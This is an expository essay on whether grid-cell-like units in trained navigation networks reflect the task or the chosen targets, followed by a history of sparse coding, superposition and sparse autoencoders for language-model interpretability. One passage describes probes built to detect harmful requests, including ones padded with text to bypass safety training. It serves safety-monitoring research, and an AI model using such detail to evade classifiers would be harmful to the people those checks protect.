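Grid cells seem to help an animal keep track of where it is. In 2018 two teams reported similar units in networks trained to navigate, and the dispute since then has been about which part of the training produced them. Critics agreed that such units could appear, but argued that researchers had built the pattern into the answers they trained the networks to give. A comparison with random networks can't settle this, because it can show that training produced a unit but not which part of the training was responsible.

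### Place cells and grid cells in the brain

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells, which are cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Many place cells have several such places, called fields, which vary in size. A single cell can have as many as 20 fields, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

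Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Torkel Hafting and colleagues, working with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, described them in 2005. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each place has six nearest neighbours, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize for discovering place cells and grid cells.

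Grid cells come in groups called modules, and a rat has only a few modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next, although published estimates range from 1.2 to 1.7.

Using several spacings lets a few grid cells distinguish many positions. Suppose a corridor is 120 cm long and one module has three cells that take turns firing, switching every 10 cm, so each fires every 30 cm. A second module has four cells, each of which fires every 40 cm. Each of the corridor's twelve 10 cm stretches then has its own pair of active cells, although no single cell identifies a position. These seven grid cells distinguish as many stretches as twelve place cells with one field each. With a third module of five cells, 12 cells could distinguish 60 stretches.

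The regular pattern also makes path integration easy, that is, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. If the second cell in the three-cell module is active and the animal moves 10 cm forward, the third cell becomes active next, wherever in the corridor the animal is. Cells with irregularly scattered fields follow no such rule. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) make this argument in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of theories of grid cells. They cite an experiment on mice in which removing a receptor from the region disrupted the animals' grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. They consider the evidence from such experiments strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, were more cautious,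 because it is hard to disturb grid cells without affecting the cells around them.

### How researchers compute a grid score

To test whether a unit is grid-like, researchers divide the arena into small squares, often 2 cm across, and average the unit's activity in each one. They then slide a copy of this map over the original and record how well the two match at every shift. For a triangular lattice, the resulting map of matches has a central peak surrounded by six others. Finally, they rotate this second map in steps of 30 degrees and correlate each rotated version with the unrotated one. A triangular lattice matches itself after rotations of 60 and 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150.

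grid score = lower correlation at 60° or 120° − highest correlation at 30°, 90° or 150°

If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 at the first two angles and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the others, the score is 0.7 − (−0.2), or 0.9. A square lattice scores below zero because it matches itself when rotated 90 degrees.

A high grid score doesn't guarantee a lattice. A map with three blobs in a triangle can score high without repeating, and smooth random patterns sometimes score high by chance. The result therefore depends on the threshold and comparison a team chooses.

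### The claim of 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to work out their coordinates in a simulated arena from their velocity. They reported grid-like units, units that responded near the walls and units that responded in bands. Many of the grid-like units had square lattices rather than the hexagonal ones found in animals. The grid-like and border units appeared during training in an order consistent with studies of young animals.

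Banino, Barry and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, made the better-known claim the same year in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. They simulated a rodent wandering around a square arena 2.2 m wide. The network received the animal's speed and turning and had to output the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is pointing. Between its input and output, the network had a recurrent layer and a layer of 512 simpler units. At each training step, the team silenced a random half of these 512 units, a technique called dropout, to discourage the network from relying on any one unit.

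After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network misjudged its position by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. Of its 512 units, 129 (25.2 per cent) had higher grid scores than expected from maps with shuffled fields. When the team retrained the network 100 times, the average share was 23 per cent. The grid spacings fell into three clusters around 47, 70 and 106 cm, which looked like modules with a ratio of about 1.5 between successive spacings. Banino and colleagues wrote that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

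In their own control experiment, no grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint. This suggested that the task alone was not enough to produce them, which was evidence against the word "generic".

The team then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in mazes, where it took shortcuts and outperformed a human expert. Whenever the agent reached a goal, it stored the activity of the layer containing the grid-like units. Silencing the most grid-like units in this stored pattern reduced the agent's average score to 126.1, while silencing units that weren't grid-like left it at 152.5. The grid-like units evidently contributed to the agent's performance, although it still found many goals without them.

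Sorscher and colleagues later compared the network's units with a different control, maps of smoothed random noise, and found that the units' grid scores were no higher. Shuffling a unit's fields breaks up any smooth pattern, so it is a less strict test than comparison with noise that is already smooth. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked through a gap where a wall had been, the activity of most units stayed at its value at the boundary, whereas real grid cells keep firing in their usual pattern.

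### Why the targets favour a triangular lattice

Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and their colleagues asked why some networks produced square lattices, some triangular lattices and some irregular patterns. They published a first version of their answer in 2019, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. Their main network had 4,096 recurrent units and learned to convert velocity into the activity of 512 simulated place cells. Each place cell had a centre-surround shape, so it was active in one place, suppressed in a ring around it and unaffected further away.

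The theory simplifies the problem to a single unit that has to help reproduce the targets through one layer of weights. Let g be the list of the unit's activity at every position, and let P be a table of the targets, with a row for each position and a column for each place cell. The best g minimises

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + penalty for negative activity, with gᵀg = 1

The first term is the error left after the unit has reproduced as much of the table as it can. Without the penalty, the best g is the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the targets. Finding it requires only the matrix PPᵀ, which records how similar the place-cell activity is at each pair of positions.

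In the simulation, all the place cells have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, so this similarity depends only on the distance between two positions. The patterns that account for the most variation are then waves, like the parallel ridges of a ploughed field. How much variation a wave accounts for depends on how strongly the place-cell shape contains that wavelength. If the centre has width σ₁ and the surround has width σ₂, and the two cancel out overall, that strength is

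strength at wavelength λ = exp(−2π²σ₁²/λ²) − exp(−2π²σ₂²/λ²)

The table below compares a plain bell-shaped target 12 cm wide with one that also has a surround 24 cm wide.

| Wavelength | Plain target | Target with surround |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cm | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 78 cm | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Long waves are strongest in a target without a surround, so the best pattern is as broad as the arena allows. Adding the surround removes most of the long waves and leaves a peak at a wavelength of about 78 cm. Doubling both widths would double this wavelength, so the choice of targets determines the spacing of any lattice that results.

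Waves of the favoured length work equally well in every direction, and so does any combination of them. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice, three waves 60 degrees apart can make a triangular one, and a random mixture looks irregular. The penalty on negative activity favours the triangular lattice because its troughs are shallower relative to its peaks. The sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2, while the sum of three waves whose crests meet at the same points ranges from −1.5 to 3. A unit that can't go below zero therefore loses less of the triangular pattern. Sorscher and colleagues proved more generally that a weak penalty of this kind favours trios of waves whose directions form an equilateral triangle.

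The team checked the theory on three quite different networks. With broad targets that had no surround, all three produced square lattices. Adding the surround made the patterns irregular, and forbidding negative activity as well made them triangular. This accounts for the square lattices in Cueva and Wei's network, whose units could take negative values. One of the three networks produced triangular lattices even though it received no velocity input and did no path integration.

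The team also silenced units in the main network. Silencing those with the highest grid scores badly damaged path integration, while silencing those with the lowest had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington describe two later studies of similar networks in which band-like units did the path integration, and the networks could manage without their grid units. A further study offered a possible explanation, in which the network tracks movement along two separate directions, using a ring of band-like units for each, and then combines the bands into a lattice because the targets favour one. If that is right, the grid units in these networks resemble the brain's in shape but not in function.

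### A sweep of more than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often networks trained on path integration develop grid units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of recurrent network, how its units responded, the training procedure, the random starting weights and the outputs the networks were trained to produce. These outputs were coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of simulated place cells with firing fields of various shapes. A network counted as having learned path integration if it could locate the animal to within 10 cm.

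According to the McGovern Institute, nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had activity that could count as grid-like. The criterion was generous, since a single unit with a high grid score was enough. The sweep also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the 10 per cent is not the rate for navigating networks in general. A wider search would probably have found a lower rate.

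Whether grids appeared depended on what the network was trained to output. Networks trained to output coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain bell-shaped targets developed no grids. Lattices appeared reliably only with one version of the centre-surround target, the difference of softmaxes. Several earlier papers had described their target as a difference of two bell curves of equal height, but their code used the softmax version, which scales each curve by the total across all the place cells. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, they found no grids. They then tried other differences of bell curves in 1,086 runs, in the range where the theory allowed lattices. Only one run did better than the softmax target, and two more runs with the same settings but different starting weights did poorly.

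Even the successful target was sensitive to the width of its place fields, and nothing about navigation favors the width that worked well. In a summary of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues report that fields 11 or 13 cm wide produced grids much less often than fields 12 cm wide.

The team also made the targets more like real place cells by giving each one several fields of different sizes. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

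Even the networks that developed grid cells lacked the brain's modules. Nearly every run produced a single grid spacing, which increased with the width of the target fields. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the programmer's settings fixed the spacings, so the spacings couldn't serve as predictions about animals, even though the three clusters of spacings reported in 2018 had seemed to match the brain.

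### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Ganguli and their colleagues replied the same year. They treated the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained which targets would work. They reported that grids were robust for widths between 11 and 13 cm in networks of 4,096 units, whereas the critics had used 1,024. They also released new code that produced square lattices from plain bell-shaped targets. The fullest account of the reply used here comes from their opponents, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

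In their reply, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their original sweep of widths from 8 to 20 cm with 4,096 units and again found that grids depended heavily on the width. The two sides had tested different ranges, so a network could tolerate a change of 1 cm and still fail to form grids over most of the wider range.

The new code used 50 per cent dropout and a more complicated network than the theory's main experiments. When the critics reduced the dropout, or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, the lattices disappeared but the network could still path-integrate. They also found a gap in the theory's account of non-negative activity. Forbidding negative activity raised the scores for triangular lattices, as predicted, but raised the scores for square lattices even more, and the same networks contained both.

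Their main objection was that the theory explains how patterns in the targets produce patterns in the units, whether or not the network navigates. Simple networks that only reproduce their own input can develop grids from the same targets without any velocity input. The special targets also don't make path integration more accurate, so performance on the task is no reason to choose them.

Both camps accept that networks can path-integrate without triangular lattices, that the shape of the targets matters greatly, and that the best centre-surround targets, combined with non-negative activity, can produce triangular lattices with a single spacing. They disagree about how precisely the settings must be tuned, whether plain bell-shaped targets can ever be enough, and how well a theory of one simplified unit describes a trained recurrent network. Sorscher and colleagues present grids as the result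 of path integration under simple, biologically plausible constraints, while their critics attribute them to targets designed to produce grids.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have a theory of their own, don't think the models' sensitivity to settings rules them out, since the brain could use the right settings. They see the training targets as a more serious problem, because real place cells fit a plain bell curve better than a centre-surround shape. But they also find that networks trained only to reproduce the targets form two groups of lattices rotated 30 degrees from each other, a pattern nobody has seen in animals. Neither camp's main claim is quite right for these models, then, because the targets produce the lattices but adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module.

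Comparisons with recordings can't settle the matter. Sorscher and colleagues used their network's units to predict the activity maps of 778 cells from the entorhinal cortex of rats, and did nearly as well as when they used cells from other rats. But the 2018 DeepMind network, whose units were no more grid-like than noise, predicted the maps about as well, and so did random maps with the same averages and correlations as the real cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a network's score depends mostly on how varied its activity is, because more varied activity gives the fitting procedure more patterns to combine.

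### Would anyone have predicted grid cells?

Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly improbable that anyone training networks to path-integrate would have predicted grid cells without already knowing about them. Someone without that knowledge would probably have chosen coordinates or plain bell-shaped place cells as the output, and neither choice produced grids in the sweep. In 2017 Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete, a co-author of the critique, had trained networks that solved hard navigation problems without developing grid-like units. Cueva and Wei did find lattices with coordinates as the output, but the square ones would have led to the wrong prediction.

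A hand-designed model came closest to predicting grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington note that in 1997, eight years before grid cells were discovered, Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton suggested that a limited set of cells could cover a large space by repeating their fields. Their model implied a lattice, although a square one. After the discovery, hand-designed models made predictions that experiments confirmed. One was that two grid cells should keep the same relationship in every environment and even during sleep.

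Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who wasn't involved in the critique, told the McGovern Institute that a network is useful when it makes a prediction that researchers then test in the brain. Reproducing a known result is less impressive, because a network has many adjustable parts. By that standard, the 2018 networks showed that training can produce units resembling grid cells, but gave little independent reason to expect grid cells in an animal.

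### Grids without place-cell targets

Later models tried to obtain grids from more general requirements. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, represented the animal's position by the activity of all the units together and used velocity to update it. Their added constraint makes equal steps across the floor produce equal changes in the activity, whatever the direction:

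size of the change in activity = s × length of the step

Here s is a constant, and the rule applies only to short steps. Xu and colleagues found the rule crucial for triangular lattices in several types of recurrent network. It is easier to justify than a suppressed ring around each place cell, because an animal might well benefit from a map that treats all directions alike. But Dorrell and Whittington show that a closely related rule favours waves of one length, much as the centre-surround targets did. The designer still chooses the spacing, though less directly, by setting the range over which the rule applies.

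Getting several modules requires something else. Many training objectives go on rewarding a network for separating two positions that it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington describe an alternative from their own earlier work, in which the penalty for a pair of positions shrinks as their activities move apart:

penalty = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two patterns of activity and σ is a chosen scale. A pair with identical activity adds 1 to the total, a pair one σ apart adds 0.61, and a pair three σ apart adds only 0.01. The network therefore gains most by separating positions that it still confuses, which is what a combination of modules does well. The review compares the best codes when there are fewer units than positions:

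| Penalty | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding separation | Place cells | One grid module |
| Stops once positions are distinct | Irregular cells with several fields | Several grid modules |

When units are plentiful, place cells are the best code in all four cases. Grids therefore depend on a shortage of units as well as on the task.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, their own and a 2023 network by Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues, in which several modules of aligned lattices arise as the best solution. The 2023 network receives velocities but does not output a position. Its training penalises giving different places similar activity, using more activity than necessary, and treating equal steps unequally. The critics had already proposed in 2022 that general requirements of this kind, such as non-negative activity and a very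 large range, might be enough to produce grids. They drew these requirements from earlier analyses of the strengths of grid codes.

The objection that the lattice was in the targets doesn't apply to these two models, but Harris's point still applies, because the researchers chose the requirements knowing which code they hoped to explain. The models also leave out cells in the entorhinal cortex that combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction of movement. Recordings suggest that these cells shift the grid's activity as the animal moves. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no model derived from a task has yet reproduced these cells together with several aligned modules.

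### Grid and place units in one network

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, tried to obtain both grid cells and place cells without supplying either. Their network has to predict what a simulated animal will sense next, given its speed, its turning and a noisy, incomplete version of what it senses now. Only half of the network's 2,048 units receive outside input. Each unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits all of them, a rule neuroscientists call Dale's law.

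After training, the network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. The grid-like units were mostly in the half without outside input. Across ten runs with different starting weights, the number of place-like units barely changed (mean 299.4, standard deviation 4.9), but the number of grid-like units varied much more (mean 30.0, standard deviation 19.2). The team set the grid-score threshold at 0.3, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had used 0.8 in their sweep. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the count of grid-like units from 58 to 542, including units whose lattices were distorted near the walls.

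The team applied this looser threshold to the network trained under 1,000 combinations of noise, missing input and decay speed. Place-like units appeared under almost all of them. Grid-like patterns were more common with high noise and did not appear when too much input was missing. A comparison with smoothed noise matters at such a low threshold, because the same kind of comparison undermined the grid units reported in 2018.

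The model avoids the most damaging objection because its training includes no place cells and no coordinates. Its simulated senses still contain some spatial structure, because Wang and colleagues designed them so that nearby places produce similar observations. In Sorscher's theory, any output with the right pattern of similarity across space can produce grids, even if it does not resemble place cells. Real surroundings also look similar from neighbouring spots, so this assumption is far more natural than a centre-surround target. Varying how quickly the observations change with distance would show whether that rate sets the grid spacing.

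The result also depends on several design choices. The first design connected an existing model of place cells to a group of units that received motion signals, and it produced stripes and irregular fields but no triangular lattices. In the final design, dropping Dale's law reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3, and letting each unit learn its own baseline activity eliminated them. Removing the motion signals did not eliminate them, presumably because the network could infer its movement from the changing observations. Dale's law has a much better basis in biology than a particular width of place field, but the team still arrived at this combination of choices while looking for grids. The network also produced only one module.

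Wang and colleagues' model reproduced other findings from rodents besides the original pattern. Place-like units appeared before grid-like ones during training, just as place cells appear before grid cells in young rats. When training continued in a maze of narrow, parallel corridors, the lattices broke into separate pieces, as those of grid cells had in a 2009 experiment on rodents. The model also predicts that place cells will keep their fields in the same locations when the maze replaces the open arena, even while the grids break up. The 2009 experiment didn't report this, so recording place cells in such a maze would test the model on a result that its designers didn't have in advance.

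## Sparse coding, superposition and the search for better units than neurons, 1996 to 2026

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex describes each image with only a few active cells out of a large population. When they trained a program based on this idea on photographs of nature, it developed small striped filters much like those of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Almost thirty years later, researchers used nearly the same formula to analyze language models, because single units had turned out to be a poor guide to what those models contain.

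### Describing an image with few active cells

Sparse coding treats a patch of an image as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by the activity of one cell:

patch ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

The program looks for the activities and patterns that minimise

E = ‖patch − sum of patterns‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, but later work mostly uses this one. For each patch, the program first settles on the activities and then adjusts the patterns slightly, much as a predictive coding network settles before its weights change. The patterns must keep a fixed length because the program could otherwise lower the penalty by making the patterns larger and the activities smaller.

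A patch of two pixels shows what the penalty does. Suppose there are three patterns, each of length 1: the first pixel alone (1, 0), the second pixel alone (0, 1), and both together (0.71, 0.71). If both pixels have a brightness of 1, the two single-pixel patterns can rebuild the patch with a total activity of 2, but the third pattern can do it alone with an activity of 1.41, so the penalty favours the third pattern. If only the first pixel is bright, the first pattern needs an activity of 1, and any other combination needs more. Without the penalty, there would be no reason to prefer any one of the infinitely many combinations that rebuild either patch perfectly.

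This code is overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on such codes in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Because the patterns overlap, the cells compete to account for the image, so a cell's response depends on which other cells could account for the same content. Olshausen and Field suggested that this competition might explain why the responses of real simple cells differ slightly from a weighted sum of their inputs.

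Several methods besides sparse coding produce edge-like filters, so the filters alone can't show that the cortex uses any particular one. The original learning rule for sparse coding also adjusted each connection using information about the receptive fields of many distant cells. It is hard to see how the cortex could do that, although later versions worked with local rules.

### Units with several meanings

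The InceptionV1 unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was an early sign that networks would be hard to explain unit by unit. The problem seemed worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic.

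When that unit is active, an observer can't tell which of the four kinds of text caused it. Silencing it may damage the model's handling of all four. A strong weight from it to a later unit might matter for Korean but be incidental for citations. The weights of the curve detectors could be interpreted because the units they connected each had one main meaning, so interpreting weights in the same way doesn't work for units with four.

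Neuroscientists had found something similar in the prefrontal cortex, where many cells are hard to label. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Many of the cells responded to particular combinations of object, position in the sequence and type of memory test. This is the memory experiment that Hopfieldians cite, and Rigotti and colleagues likewise argued that such cells make a simple readout more powerful.

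Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are only partly alike. A cell of the kind Rigotti's team described responds to a combination, such as a certain object in second place, whereas the language-model unit responds to either citations or Korean. Mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many cells and so adds dimensions. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is nearly the reverse, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Both are reasons to study populations, but a method for undoing one wouldn't necessarily undo the other.

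### Three features in two dimensions

That explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to pass several features through a narrower layer and then recover them.

Suppose the layer has two units, so its activations are points on a plane, and the network has to store three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To store an input, the network adds the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow. An arrow at 120 degrees to another extends −0.5 along it, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The network then replaces negative readings with zero.

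| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the network recovers it perfectly. With two, it recovers only those two, each at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel out and it recovers nothing.

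Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is only 43 per cent, and the network would do better to store two features properly and drop the third.

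Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

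In a layer of 1,000 units, at most 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of units. A real network could therefore store many more features than it has units, with only a little interference between them.

Cutting off negative readings is essential for recovering features that share a dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with two features that point in opposite directions along a line. As the features become rarer, a readout that removes negatives recovers almost all of their variation, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half.

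None of this proves that superposition causes the polysemantic units in real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise. Shi and colleagues point out that units can be polysemantic even in a network with enough dimensions for all its features. If the features are perpendicular to one another, and so don't overlap, but lie at an angle to the units, each unit responds partly to several features.

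### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in superposition, finding them means solving Olshausen and Field's problem with a layer's activations in place of an image patch. In an early test, Conjecture, an AI safety company, built artificial activations from features it had chosen. A very simple network with a penalty on its activity recovered those features.

That network is a sparse autoencoder. Someone first runs a large amount of text through the language model and records the activations x of one layer. The autoencoder then processes each x in two steps. Its encoder computes a number for every feature in its dictionary:

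f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W holds a row of weights for each feature, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU means replacing negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the familiar sum:

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts in which each feature is active and tries to describe what they have in common.

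The encoder makes a single pass, whereas sparse coding searches for the best set of activities, so the encoder can be less accurate. In the triangle of arrows, if A and B are both present at full strength, an encoder that reads along the three arrows gets 0.5 for each and rebuilds only half of the activation. A search would find that A and B at full strength fit exactly. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method because it could handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself could not extract.

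### From 512 units to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward units. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activations and focused on one with 4,096 features, of which 168 were never active.

One member of the team then rated how well features and units could be explained, without knowing which was which. He checked weak responses as well as strong ones, because many units seem to have a single meaning when only their strong responses are checked. The median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12. He rated only 162 features and units, but a language model that wrote and tested explanations on a larger scale also did much better with the features.

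One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody examining single units would have found the feature. Silencing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic script. These effects are better evidence than the ratings, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations and so could not have been fitted to produce features with sensible effects on the output.

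The team also trained the transformer again from different starting weights and looked for matching features. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for units. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit it got from the layer. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5 per cent.

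Huben, Cunningham and colleagues had been developing the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). It was unclear whether the approach would work on a model that people used.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. Other features responded to errors in code, to flattery and to descriptions of deception.

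The bridge feature is in some ways the language model's counterpart to the Halle Berry cell, though it is a direction rather than a unit. It also passed a test that nobody could run on the patient, in which the team turned the feature up and observed the result.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of the features were never active. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

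### Dictionaries that change with their size

Bricken and colleagues had already found that a larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, one mostly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encoded ordinary text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They interpreted this as seeing the same territory at a higher resolution. Researchers had hoped that a dictionary would list the parts a network really uses, in which case a larger one should add missing parts and leave the existing ones alone.

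In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that smaller dictionaries were incomplete, missing information that larger ones captured. They also found that the entries of larger dictionaries weren't basic units. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, it decomposed many of them into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

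The penalty on activity helps explain why. In the two-pixel example, the penalty was 1.41 for using the pattern for both pixels and 2 for using the two single-pixel patterns. Even if a network stored the two pixels separately, an autoencoder with a spare entry would still reduce activity by learning a third feature for the combination. A description in terms of the network's own parts is not guaranteed to have the lowest penalty.

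### Random networks and random directions

As an untrained control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's weights. Most of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make sense of the others. They concluded that training had created structure beyond what was in the text. This is largely compatible with Heap and colleagues' 2025 finding that explanations scored about equally well for trained and random versions of larger models. A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe, so a random network can get a high automatic score even when a person looking at its features would notice how trivial they are.

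Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. This is more worrying for the method, because the activations came from trained models and the scores still didn't distinguish learned features from nearly arbitrary ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary autoencoders on made-up data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. Conjecture's earlier success on such data evidently depended on the details of the data.

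These results undermine the practice of judging a whole dictionary by how well someone can describe its features or how accurately it rebuilds the activations. They don't weaken the case for the Arabic feature, which is supported by separate experiments that silenced it and forced it on.

### Simple baselines on practical tasks

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a dictionary of a model's real concepts should help with some task outside interpretability. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including those with text added to bypass a model's safety training.

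The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The other probes could use only one or a few dictionary features. The team expected these to do better on new kinds of requests, because a probe limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

The ordinary probe instead did better on new data, where it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost without error, scoring 0.999 out of 1. Dictionary probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of requests but did worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information. Even an ordinary probe scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data when it used the activations the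 autoencoder had rebuilt.

The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on many more datasets. They tested conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce or wrongly labelled data, but ordinary probes did better on average in all of them. They could also find flaws in a dataset about as well without an autoencoder. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, the team said they had wanted the autoencoders to win and were repeatedly misled by promising results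 that vanished once they found a strong baseline.

### What the defenders answered

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that detecting harmful requests was a poor test of a dictionary's quality. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts. Even if a dictionary split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful parts, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of those parts might not generalise better than one that could use all the activations.

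Marks saw more promise where no one has the examples needed to train an ordinary probe. In one of his experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed this bias by deleting the dictionary features that concerned gender, without any examples in which gender failed to predict profession. Marks admitted that someone had since got good results by just deleting gendered words, so the task had been easier than he thought.

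A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision had rested on more than one experiment. Attempts to use dictionaries for other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, had also disappointed, and the successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. If the method were as good as people had hoped, uses for it should have been easier to find.

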